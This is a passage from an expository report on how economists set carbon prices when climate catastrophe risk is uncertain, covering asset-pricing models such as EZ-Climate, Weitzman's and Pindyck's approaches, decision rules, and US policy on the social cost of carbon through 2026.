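The first step replaces the uncertain well-being of the next period with its certainty equivalent, Q. The second combines Q with present consumption, C, giving the future a weight of w. If γ equals η, the result is the ordinary utility function. Daniel and colleagues set γ at 7 and η at about 1.1. For the coin toss between $80,000 and $20,000, a γ of 2 gives a certainty equivalent of $32,000 and a γ of 7 gives about $22,400, so people with the higher γ would pay much more to avoid the gamble, even if the discount rate did not rise.

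The model uses a tree of possible futures that starts in 2015 and branches in 2030, 2060, 2100, 2200 and 2300. At each branching, people are equally likely to get good or bad news about how fragile the climate is, and they then decide how far to cut emissions. By 2300 no uncertainty remains. Bad news does the most harm when it comes late, because people have less time to respond.

The risk of a tipping point rises with temperature, from 25% in each 30-year period at 3 °C of warming to certainty at 6 °C. A tipping point permanently lowers consumption by a random amount that averages about 5%. The chance that it halves consumption is only about one in 260,000, so these catastrophes are much milder than the ones Weitzman had in mind.

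In the main case the price rises briefly and then falls for centuries. Higher risk aversion raises both the price and the share of it that comes from the risk premium. However, the model's design determines the sign of that premium. Consumption grows by 1.5% a year before climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and there are no other shocks, so only the climate can make people unexpectedly poor and the beta must be negative. If growth were also uncertain, the beta could be positive.

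Larry Epstein, one of the two economists these preferences are named after, later argued with two co-authors against using them to describe individuals. Daniel and colleagues acknowledge the objection but say that their model covers only risks to society as a whole.

### Learning and cheaper technology

Daniel and colleagues give two reasons for the falling price: uncertainty resolves, and cutting emissions gets cheaper. The first has a smaller effect than one might expect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the climate is fragile and a tonne of emissions will do $1,000 of damage, and a 90% chance that it will do $50. The expected damage is $145. In 30 years, scientists will find evidence that either raises the chance of a fragile climate to 30% or lowers it to 5%. The chance of bad news must be 20% for these to average to today's 10%. Expected damage will then be either $335 or $97.50, and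 the average of these, weighted by their chances, is still $145.

The expected damage is $335 after bad news and $97.50 after good news. Good news is more likely, so the price will probably fall, but the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still $145. If people expected the evidence to lower their estimate on average, they should lower it now.

The average price can fall over time if bad news also makes people poorer. Suppose an extra dollar is worth twice as much after bad news as after good news. Ignoring interest, today's price is $177 a tonne because the $335 outcome gets more weight. The average price falls to $145 once the news arrives, because it no longer includes a risk premium. But with a safe interest rate of 1.7% over the 30 years, today's price is only $107, and it rises to $145 on average. For learning alone to make the price fall, the risk premium would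 have to be much larger or the interest rate close to zero.

Cheaper technology has a stronger effect when cuts are already deep. In EZ-Climate, avoiding the last tonne of an 80% cut in emissions costs about $183 with 2015 technology. If costs fall by 1.5% a year, the price can fall to $86 after 50 years and still achieve the same cut. When Daniel and colleagues removed technological progress, prices were higher at the start and at the end, and the path became flatter.

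*Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2024) updates EZ-Climate with estimates of warming, damage and costs from the IPCC's sixth report. Its tree begins in 2020, with a damage function drawn at random from three and risk aversion set at 10. In the worst combinations of climate sensitivity and damage, the world loses half its output or more. With a 2% discount rate, the best policy cuts emissions by about 85% early on and keeps warming just below 1.5 °C in 2100. Warming reaches almost 2 °C at a rate of 2.5% and more than 2 °C at 3%.

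The price also falls over time in Bauer and colleagues' study. They attribute the fall entirely to better technology in one passage and to both risk and technology in another. These explanations are consistent if risk explains why the price starts high and technology explains why it falls. In their sensitivity tests, the discount rate accounts for most of the variation in prices before 2100, and the pace of technological progress accounts for most of it afterwards. Risk aversion has little effect on prices, which weakens the claim that the price is high because it provides insurance.

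In the working paper that preceded the article, Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023) report that costlier emission cuts raise the 2020 price by $50, or 20%, which implies a main figure of about $250 a tonne. That is five times the $50 in DICE-2023, but most of the gap comes from the discount rate, because DICE-2023 gives $176 at a constant discount rate of 2%.

### The cost of waiting

If the carbon price should be highest now, delay is expensive. Daniel and colleagues ruled out emission cuts in the first period of their 2019 model, then calculated how much extra consumption people would need during that period to be as well off as under the best policy. They would need an extra 11% of consumption a year for a five-year delay, 23% for ten years and 36% for 15 years. The total cost grows roughly with the square of the delay, because a longer delay raises the yearly loss and makes it last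 longer. A ten-year delay would cost about $100 trillion.

In *The welfare cost of delayed climate policy*, an October 2026 working paper, Daniel, Litterman and colleagues estimate the best price for 2025 at about $190 a tonne and the cost of a ten-year delay at about 4% of consumption a year, or $3.6 trillion. That cost is about a sixth of the 2019 figure, so the estimate depends heavily on the version of the model.

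The newer paper also finds that cutting emissions by about 30%, roughly half of the best rate, avoids about two thirds of the loss from doing nothing. A price of about $63, a third of the best price, is enough to achieve this because the first cuts are the cheapest.

The two papers differ on how a delay affects the price. In the 2019 model, the price is lower than it would have been without a delay, because people face more damage whatever they do and further cuts bring less benefit. One likely cause is the tipping point, which does no further harm once the climate has passed it. In the 2026 paper, the price is higher after a delay, and deeper cuts still can't undo the losses. *Climate uncertainty, financial frictions and constrained efficient carbon taxation* (2022) also finds slightly higher taxes after a delay of 10 or 20 years. The change in price therefore doesn't show whether waiting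 was harmless or whether the danger has passed, so Daniel and colleagues measure the harm from delay by the loss of well-being.

### When new evidence arrives

In these models' trees, new information arrives on fixed dates, but real learning has been less regular. In *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* (2018), Wagner and Zeckhauser noted that the likely range for climate sensitivity had been stuck at 1.5 to 4.5 °C for more than 35 years. Three years later, the IPCC narrowed the range in its sixth report.

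*Beliefs, evidence, and climate action* (Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2026) finds that a narrower range lowers the carbon price for a policymaker who takes the reports at face value, because it makes extreme warming less likely. But policymakers also have beliefs of their own, and more precise evidence should change those beliefs more. If the fifth report did not persuade someone to do more about the climate, the sixth may still give them a stronger reason to invest in clean energy.

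A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose both reports' estimates are bell curves centred on 3 °C, with standard deviations of 1.5 °C for the fifth report and 0.75 °C for the sixth. A sceptical policymaker starts with an estimate of 2 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. Bayesian updating averages the policymaker's estimate with a report's, giving more weight to the more precise one.

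| | After the fifth report | After the sixth report |
|---|---|---|
| Report at face value, average sensitivity | 3.0 °C | 3.0 °C |
| Report at face value, expected damage | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| Sceptic, average sensitivity | 2.3 °C | 2.6 °C |
| Sceptic, expected damage | 6.0 | 7.3 |

Expected damage here is the average of the squared sensitivity, so it is only a relative measure. It falls by 15% for someone who takes the reports at face value and rises by 22% for the sceptic. Both are reasonable responses to the same evidence from the sixth report. The chance of more than 5 °C falls for both people, though, so if catastrophe accounts for most of the price, the sceptic's price could fall too, by an amount that depends on the shape of the tail.

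Passing a tipping point can push the carbon price down or up. When economists describe a falling price, they may therefore mean the average across possible futures, which can fall even if the price stays constant until a catastrophe happens. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, the price is $71 before the catastrophe and $11 after it. If the hazard rate is 4% a year, there is a 56% chance that the catastrophe has happened within 20 years, and the average price falls to about $38. But if it has not happened, the price is still $71. A government that set its price to follow the average would lower it before a catastrophe even though the risk had not fallen.

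### Justified revisions and unstable prices

A carbon price should change when the evidence changes. In the example with a fragile climate, a government would be right to raise its price from $107 to $335 after bad news, even though this roughly triples it. A price is unstable if it changes while the evidence stays the same, which can be tested by repeating the calculation with the old evidence and a new cut-off.

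Good and bad news should balance out on average, so nobody should be able to predict which way the next revision will go. The price in DICE is much higher in the 2023 version than in the 1992 version, partly because of damage studies that weren't available in 1992. But if the price keeps rising from one version to the next, each version probably left out damage that people already had reason to expect.

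Some inputs to the asset-pricing models are choices rather than evidence. Daniel and colleagues found that their 2015 price depends heavily on the temperature at which a tipping point becomes certain and on how severe it can be. They describe their choice of 6 °C for that temperature as too cautious at best and arbitrary at worst. Using 5 °C in the next version of the model would change the price even without any new finding about the climate.

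The structure of the tree also keeps the price from becoming infinite. In the 2023 working paper, Bauer and colleagues sort their simulated futures from mildest to worst, divide them into 32 groups and replace each group with its average. The worst outcome people in the model can face is therefore the average of the worst 3% of futures. A one-in-10,000 catastrophe makes that average slightly worse, but people never face it on its own, so their risk aversion adds little weight to it. Bauer and colleagues cite work showing that adding more decision dates to such a model changes little. That is good evidence that the price is stable for ordinary risks, but only dividing the worst group more finely could show whether it is stable for the rarest ones.

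## Other ways to set the price when catastrophe risk is unknown

A government that doubts anyone can measure the chance of a climate catastrophe still has to set a carbon price, even if that price is zero. Economists have suggested several ways to do this without a full calculation of expected damages. A government can ignore the rarest outcomes, set a limit on warming and charge whatever price meets it, ask experts, or follow a decision rule that needs no probabilities. Each method gives a usable price but includes a judgement about the catastrophe, often one that is easy to miss.

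### Ignoring the rarest outcomes

An analyst who ignores all outcomes above some severity, or below some probability, always gets a finite price. People do much the same when they disregard the chance of a meteorite landing on their house. The difficulty for climate policy is deciding where to set the cutoff.

Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, measured how much it matters at what concentration greenhouse gases settle. He assumed that this concentration then stays fixed and that consumption grows by 2% a year. After 150 years, warming permanently cuts consumption according to his steep damage function, by half at 6 °C and by 99% at 12 °C. He set η at 3 and ρ at zero, which gives a discount rate of 6%, so that the results could not be attributed to a low rate. For climate sensitivity he used a lognormal curve, which has a thinner tail than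 his Pareto curve but a fatter one than a bell curve.

Weitzman then calculated what share of their consumption people would give up, now and for ever, to avoid all climate change. At 750 parts per million (ppm), a level that the best policies in some models approach, the answer was 42% if warming could not go above 18 °C. He chose that cap arbitrarily. The answer fell to 9% with a cap of 12 °C and rose to 62% with a cap of 24 °C.

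His formulas imply that, with the 18 °C cap, more than nine tenths of the expected loss comes from warming of 12 °C or more, which has a probability of about 0.4%. They also show what happens if an analyst drops the most extreme outcomes according to their probability instead of capping the temperature:

| Ignore the worst outcomes with a combined probability of | Warming beyond which nothing counts | Share of consumption people would give up |
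|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10.6 °C | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.3 °C | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18.3 °C | 36% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 22.6 °C | 54% |

These are shares of consumption for avoiding all warming, not prices per tonne, but a carbon price calculated from the same model would depend on the same tail. Someone who ignores risks of one in 1,000 or less would give very different advice from someone who ignores only risks of one in 10,000 or less, and no observation of the climate could show which of them is right.

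A second problem with a probability threshold is that the result depends on how the analyst groups the outcomes. Suppose an agency ignores any risk below one in 1,000, and the chance that warming destroys civilisation is one in 500, so the agency counts it. If its staff instead list four separate ways it could happen, each with a chance of one in 2,000, the agency ignores all four, although the total risk is the same.

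The cut-off matters much less if the planner discounts the future more heavily. When Weitzman used the 2007 DICE values (ρ = 1.5%, η = 2), people would give up only about 1% of consumption at 750 ppm, even with the steep damage function. The discount rate was 5.5%, slightly below his own 6%. The two sets of values give nearly the same result in ordinary DICE, which has no uncertainty, but very different results once a catastrophe is possible. An analyst who uses a cut-off can at least publish the price for several cut-offs, and can defend the price if it hardly changes.

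### Pricing a limit on warming

A government can set a carbon price without valuing climate damage if it first chooses a maximum temperature or greenhouse gas concentration. It then works out what emissions are compatible with that limit and estimates the price that would make emitters cut that far. This price is based on the cost of cutting emissions, which economists can study in existing markets.

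Weitzman argued for treating concentration limits as insurance. In his base case, with the lognormal curve and the 18 °C cap, holding concentrations at 650 ppm instead of 750 ppm is worth 30% of consumption. Going from 650 to 550 ppm is worth another 15%, but going from 550 to 450 ppm is worth only about 2%, because extreme temperatures are already very unlikely at 550 ppm. If each step cost around 5% of consumption, a government would stop near 550 ppm. Weitzman did not estimate the costs, so he recommended no particular limit. His figures also depend on the tail of the curve. At 750 ppm, people would give up 73% of consumption with the Pareto curve and 19% with the bell curve.

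The economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz are the best-known advocates of deriving a price from a limit. They chaired an international commission that concluded in 2017 that meeting the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would require a carbon price of at least $40 to $80 a tonne by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030, alongside other climate policies. They later argued that models like DICE handle extreme risks too poorly to be used to set the goal, and that economists should take the goal as given and look for the cheapest way to reach it.

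Cost estimates for the distant future are unreliable too, since they depend on technology that nobody has invented. In 2020 Noah Kaufman and colleagues proposed choosing a date for net zero emissions and estimating only the next decade or so of prices on the path to it. For the United States to reach net zero in 2050, they estimated a price of $34 to $64 a tonne in 2025 and $77 to $124 in 2030. The US National Academies proposed a simpler rule in 2021, which Sheehan (2024) describes in *An Austrian Critique of Using Carbon Taxes to Manage Climate Catastrophe Risk*. The price would start at $40 and rise by 5% a year above inflation, reaching about $65 after ten years and $173 after thirty.

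Since 2009, the British government has valued emissions at the cost of meeting its own climate targets. It raised the figure sharply in 2021, after Parliament had made net zero by 2050 a legal goal. The central value for a tonne emitted in 2021 was £245 (more than $300), with a range from £122 to £367, and it rises to £378 by 2050. Officials use these values to judge roads, power stations and other projects, not to tax emissions, and most British emitters pay far less.

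A price derived from a limit doesn't depend on the damage function at 6 °C, and it stays finite as long as people can meet the limit. But it measures how hard the limit is to meet, not how much harm a tonne does. If solar panels become cheaper, or if regulations already force most of the cuts, the price falls although the danger is the same. Kaufman and colleagues found that their prices depended most on other policies and the price of oil. The method also gives very high prices for limits that are nearly out of reach, such as $3,557 in DICE-2023 for staying below 1.5 °C.

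Joseph Aldy and three other economists objected to the method in *Science* in 2021. They mainly argued that the social cost of carbon lets a government compare a policy's costs with its benefits, and that a price derived from a target can't do this because it takes the target for granted. Britain can use its £245 price to judge whether a rail project is a cheaper way to reach net zero than insulating houses, but not whether 2050 is the right date for reaching it.

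The choice of limit therefore still depends on the chance of catastrophe. Pindyck (2016), in *Taxes, Targets, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, describes the 2 °C limit as the result of bargaining between polluters and those harmed by the pollution. The limit has some legitimacy because governments agreed to it, but it can't reflect better information about the tail than the negotiators had. Negotiators who believed Weitzman's Pareto curve would have had reason to settle on a different limit from those who believed the bell curve.

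### Asking experts about extreme outcomes

In *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016), Pindyck proposes asking experts about catastrophe because he thinks integrated assessment models are no use for assessing it. Experts estimate how likely climate change is to reduce world output by various percentages within 50 years if governments do nothing more. They also estimate how slowly emissions would have to grow, or how fast they would have to fall, to prevent a loss of 20% or more. They need not explain what would cause the loss.

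The carbon price is then an average:

price = present value of the output saved by preventing the catastrophe / total emissions avoided

Pindyck assumes that avoiding a tonne always costs the same, so avoiding it later is cheaper in today's money. He therefore discounts future tonnes in the denominator at the same rate as benefits.

He illustrates the calculation with an imaginary expert who gives a 5% chance to a loss of 20% of output in 50 years and a 4% chance to a loss of 50%. The expected loss, including milder outcomes, is 5% of output. Without the two worst outcomes it would be 2.2%, so the benefit of preventing them is 2.8% of output after 50 years, and it grows after that. With world output of $75 trillion, growth of 2% and a discount rate of 4%, the present value of this benefit is $89 trillion. Preventing the two outcomes requires emissions to fall by 2% a year instead of rising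 by 2%, which avoids about 1.1 trillion discounted tonnes. Dividing the benefit by the tonnes avoided gives $81 a tonne.

Because Pindyck discounts both the benefits and the tonnes, the discount rate matters less than it does in DICE. His example gives a price of $101 at a 3% discount rate and $65 at 6%. In DICE-2023, raising the rate from 3% to only 5% cuts the price from $87 to $32.

A fat tail can't make Pindyck's price infinite. He counts lost output in dollars and discounts it at a fixed rate, so no outcome can cost more than all of world output. His calculation avoids the instability by leaving out the effect behind the dismal theorem, that a dollar becomes more valuable as people lose almost everything. That effect is also one of the main reasons to fear a catastrophe.

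In 2016 Pindyck sent his questions to 6,833 people who had written highly cited publications on climate change, and about 1,000 responded. *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018) reports results from the 534 whose answers were usable and not extreme. Together, their answers implied a 26% chance that climate change would cut world output by at least 20% by 2066. On average, the economists put the most likely loss in that year at 10.0% and the climate scientists put it at 11.8%. In DICE-2023, the loss doesn't reach 10% until about 5.4 °C of warming.

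The table gives the resulting prices. Each range covers three probability curves, from thin-tailed to fat-tailed, that Pindyck fitted to the answers.

| Whose answers count | Price per tonne |
|---|---|
| All 534 respondents | $209–295 |
| Only those fairly confident of their probabilities | $108–138 |
| All respondents, with more of the extreme answers removed | $147–243 |
| Only the fairly confident, with more of the extreme answers removed | $67–86 |

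The choice of respondents matters more here than the shape of the tail. Pindyck writes that the right figure is around $80 for someone who trusts economists and confident respondents and drops the outliers, and closer to $200 for someone who treats all respondents equally. Both exceed the roughly $40 that the US government was using. But the analyst again has to decide which extremes to leave out, in this case extreme opinions.

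When Pindyck calculated a separate price for each respondent, about a third of the prices were below $100 and a few were above $1,000. He used the same 3% discount rate for everyone, so the spread comes mainly from their differing views of how likely a large loss is. He takes the disagreement as a sign of how little anyone knows and does not settle on a single price.

Pindyck also lists weaknesses in the survey. Only about 9% of the people he contacted gave usable answers, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply, or may have exaggerated to influence policy. Some respondents may have overlooked existing climate policies or misunderstood what counts as output. Probabilities can't go below zero, so people who misjudge a small one are more likely to guess too high. Pindyck thinks ignoring harms such as lost ecosystems might have pushed the prices down, and he doesn't know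 whether the errors make the prices too high or too low overall.

The average measures the value per tonne of a programme of cuts lasting many decades. But an emitter deciding today whether to emit one more tonne needs the marginal value, which can be much higher near a threshold and much lower once a catastrophe is unavoidable. Pindyck prefers the average because it gives governments a steady guide and doesn't assume that future emissions follow the best path.

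Howard and Sylvan (2016) suggest keeping the models but using experts' opinions to calibrate their damage functions. Other researchers could then still check how the models get from a tonne emitted to warming to damage. *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon* also combines expert opinion with modelling, but it starts from published estimates. The experts it surveyed thought these estimates were too low, partly because they covered too few kinds of model and damage, and partly because their discount rates were too high. A statistical model trained on the estimates, and adjusted to match the experts' views about models and discounting, gave a mean of $283 a tonne, with 90% of values between $32 and $874. The mean is more than five times the old American figure, but the range is so wide that it would support almost any policy.

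### Rules that need no single probability

Decision theorists have rules for people who can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. A planner using maximin chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. A planner using minimax regret first calculates each policy's regret for each possible climate, meaning how much worse it does than the best policy for that climate. The planner then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

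An invented example shows how the two rules set a price. The figures are total losses from climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, as a percentage of consumption.

| Climate | No price | $50 a tonne | $200 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Bad | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Catastrophe that cuts can soften | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Catastrophe that cuts can't affect | 60 | 61 | 65 |

If only the mild and bad climates are possible, maximin leads to $200, because that price has the smallest worst-case loss, 7%. Minimax regret leads to $50, which is never more than one percentage point worse than the best choice, while $200 would waste 5% of consumption in the mild climate. If the planner adds the catastrophe that emissions cuts can soften, both rules lead to $200, whether its chance is one in ten or one in a billion. If the planner adds only the catastrophe that cuts can't affect, maximin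 leads to no carbon price, since paying for cuts makes the worst case slightly worse. Minimax regret still leads to $50.

Minimax regret is therefore better than maximin at taking account of whether emissions affect the catastrophe, which is what matters most for a carbon price. But both rules depend entirely on which outcomes the planner lists. If the list includes every catastrophe anyone can imagine, the most far-fetched one will decide the price. Leaving some out means judging them too unlikely to matter, which again requires a probability threshold.

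Ambiguity aversion is a milder approach. The planner considers several sets of probabilities and gives more weight to those under which a policy does badly, without relying only on the worst. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, ambiguity aversion added little to the price once the model included the tipping point.

Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, finds a larger effect. Titton assumes that nobody can put a probability on where a tipping point lies, and compares the best policy under that assumption with the best policy under complete information. The uncertainty raises the social cost of carbon by 12% to 50%, depending on the scenario. For tipping points below 2.5 °C of warming, it adds $20 to $40 a tonne. Discovering the tipping point early reduces this premium by only 9%, so Titton concludes that emissions cuts in the coming decades matter more than the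 hope of an early warning.

The two results do not directly conflict, because they use different baselines. Lemoine and Traeger measured what ambiguity aversion adds for a planner who already allows for an unknown threshold, while Titton's baseline is a planner with complete information. Some of Titton's premium would probably remain if the planner could assign ordinary probabilities to the threshold. The premium is also moderate for a reason largely unrelated to the decision rule, which is that the scenarios limit how bad the hotter climate after a tipping point can be. When losses are limited, uncertainty about the threshold affects the price much less than uncertainty about whether losses have a limit at all.

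### The risk of charging too much

Methods that allow for the worst case usually raise the price, and some critics think too high a price would itself be a disaster. A reply to Litterman published in 2013 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that a tax of $5 to $25 a tonne could be justified, even for someone who doubts most of climate science. But it predicts that no government would keep the tax there, because nobody can rule out a fat tail and campaigners could always cite a model that supports a higher figure. Many people also want emissions to end whatever economists calculate, and a $100 tax would not end them, since it adds only about $1 to a gallon of petrol, too little to stop Americans driving.

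The reply adds an argument about lobbying. Economists who want the efficient price would hardly object to a slightly higher one, because the loss is small at first, while opponents of fossil fuels would constantly push for increases. The price would drift upwards until the government was rationing energy and economic growth stopped. On this view, a government can choose only between an excessive tax and none, and should choose none.

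The claim about small losses is correct. Suppose the right price is $50 a tonne and emitters make cuts in proportion to the price. At $60, they make some cuts that cost between $50 and $60 a tonne but prevent only $50 of harm, so the average waste on those cuts is $5 a tonne. At $150, there are ten times as many wasteful cuts and the average waste is $50 a tonne, so the total loss is a hundred times as large. The same arithmetic applies to a price that is too low. Charging nothing causes 25 times as large a loss as charging $60.

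Experience since 2013 has not supported the prediction that carbon prices would keep rising and not come back down. Australia abolished its carbon tax in 2014, France froze its tax after the 2018 protests, and the world average price is still about $6 a tonne. The fear of economic ruin is reasonable only for extreme prices, because the cost of ending emissions falls so far over the century in DICE-2023.

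Sheehan, an investment analyst who writes from the free-market Austrian school of economics, disputes the comparison between a carbon tax and insurance. Sheehan argues that an insurer pools many similar risks whose frequency it knows, pays customers for their losses, and goes bankrupt if it sets premiums badly, while a carbon tax does none of these things. Sheehan adds that a tax in one country might achieve little, since the United States produced only 12.6% of the world's carbon dioxide in 2022, and that too high a tax would irreversibly transfer wealth from people today to their descendants.

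Sheehan is right that nobody can collect a payout from a carbon tax after a flood. The tax is more like a sprinkler system, which is worth its cost because it makes a fire less likely or less severe, and owners install sprinklers without knowing the exact chance of a fire. Sheehan's point about knowledge is stronger, because it applies to every method of setting the price. But it doesn't support a price of zero, which hardly any economist defends.

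In the Cato Institute's *Pricing Carbon When We Don't Know the Right Price*, also from 2013, Pindyck drew the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. He recommended starting with a tax of $20 a tonne, the US government's figure, as a rough and politically acceptable lower bound. He thought it most important to establish that emitters must pay something for the harm they cause. Governments could raise or lower the tax as they learned more. Pindyck thinks this ability to adjust makes an imperfect first price safe, while the reply to Litterman treats it as the danger.

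### What governments have done

American agencies have used estimates of the social cost of carbon since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In 2010 an interagency group set the first shared figures, with a central estimate of $21 for a tonne emitted that year. It added a fourth figure of $65 to account for possible catastrophe. This was the 95th percentile of its 150,000 simulations at a 3% discount rate, so 5% of them gave a higher price.

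The 95th percentile has an advantage over an average because it can't become infinite, since it ignores how bad the worst 5% of results are. If the worst 1% of runs had been a thousand times worse, the average would have soared, but the 95th percentile would still have been $65. It was therefore stable but barely reflected catastrophe risk, and most agencies based their decisions on the central figure anyway.

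In 2017 the first Trump administration disbanded the group and told agencies to count mainly the damage within the United States, at discount rates of 3% and 7%. That cut the figure to between about $1 and $7. In 2021 the Biden administration restored the earlier method. Updated for inflation and for emissions in 2020, it gave a central figure of $51 and a 95th percentile of $152.

The EPA's 2023 report raised its central estimate of the social cost of carbon from $51 to $190 a ton, with alternatives of $120 and $340 at other discount rates. It dropped the 95th percentile from its main figures and allowed for risk by giving more weight to damage in futures where people are poorer. Little of the increase came from catastrophe. Most of it probably came from the lower discount rate, since Rennert and colleagues, whose model the EPA partly relied on, got $80 at a rate of 3% and $185 at 2%.

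President Trump reversed the policy on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, with an executive order that disbanded the interagency group again and withdrew its estimates. Nine days later the Department of Transportation stopped using the estimates (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*, 2025). In May, Clark's memo against putting money values on emissions revoked the $190 figure (Chemnick, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, 2025).

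The memo also instructs agencies to consider emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, to do the minimum that the statute demands, and to count only effects inside the United States unless the law says otherwise. If an appeals court rules that a statute requires putting a money value on emissions, agencies should consult the Justice Department about whether to follow the ruling elsewhere. Clark lists eight kinds of uncertainty as reasons, including future growth, technology, the discount rate and whether emissions are changing the climate at all. Scientists regard that last question as settled. Lisa Friedman's report on the memo quoted Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist, as saying that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

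Growth, technology and discounting make the savings from deregulation uncertain too, yet agencies still put money values on those savings. On 12 February 2026 the EPA abolished its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and announced savings of more than $1.3 trillion (EPA, 2026). In *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, McDonald (2026) points out that the figure leaves out the standards' benefits, and that by one of the EPA's own calculations abolishing the standards could cost Americans billions.

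The EPA then repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants, in a final rule that came out on 17 September 2026 and took effect on 16 November. Its analysis of the proposed repeal put no money value on the extra climate damage, according to E&E News' *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, gives the EPA's estimate of the savings as $160 billion. In late October the administration also decided to rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production, as Zycher (2026) notes in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*.

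The federal government can account for climate damage without settling on a price. Clark's memo requires any estimates agencies make to follow official guidance from 2003, which recommends a break-even calculation when an important benefit has no agreed money value. Suppose a repeal saves companies $100 billion and adds a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It is worthwhile only if each tonne does less than $100 of damage. Officials could publish that figure without knowing the chance of a catastrophe, and readers could compare it with $51, $190 or any other estimate.
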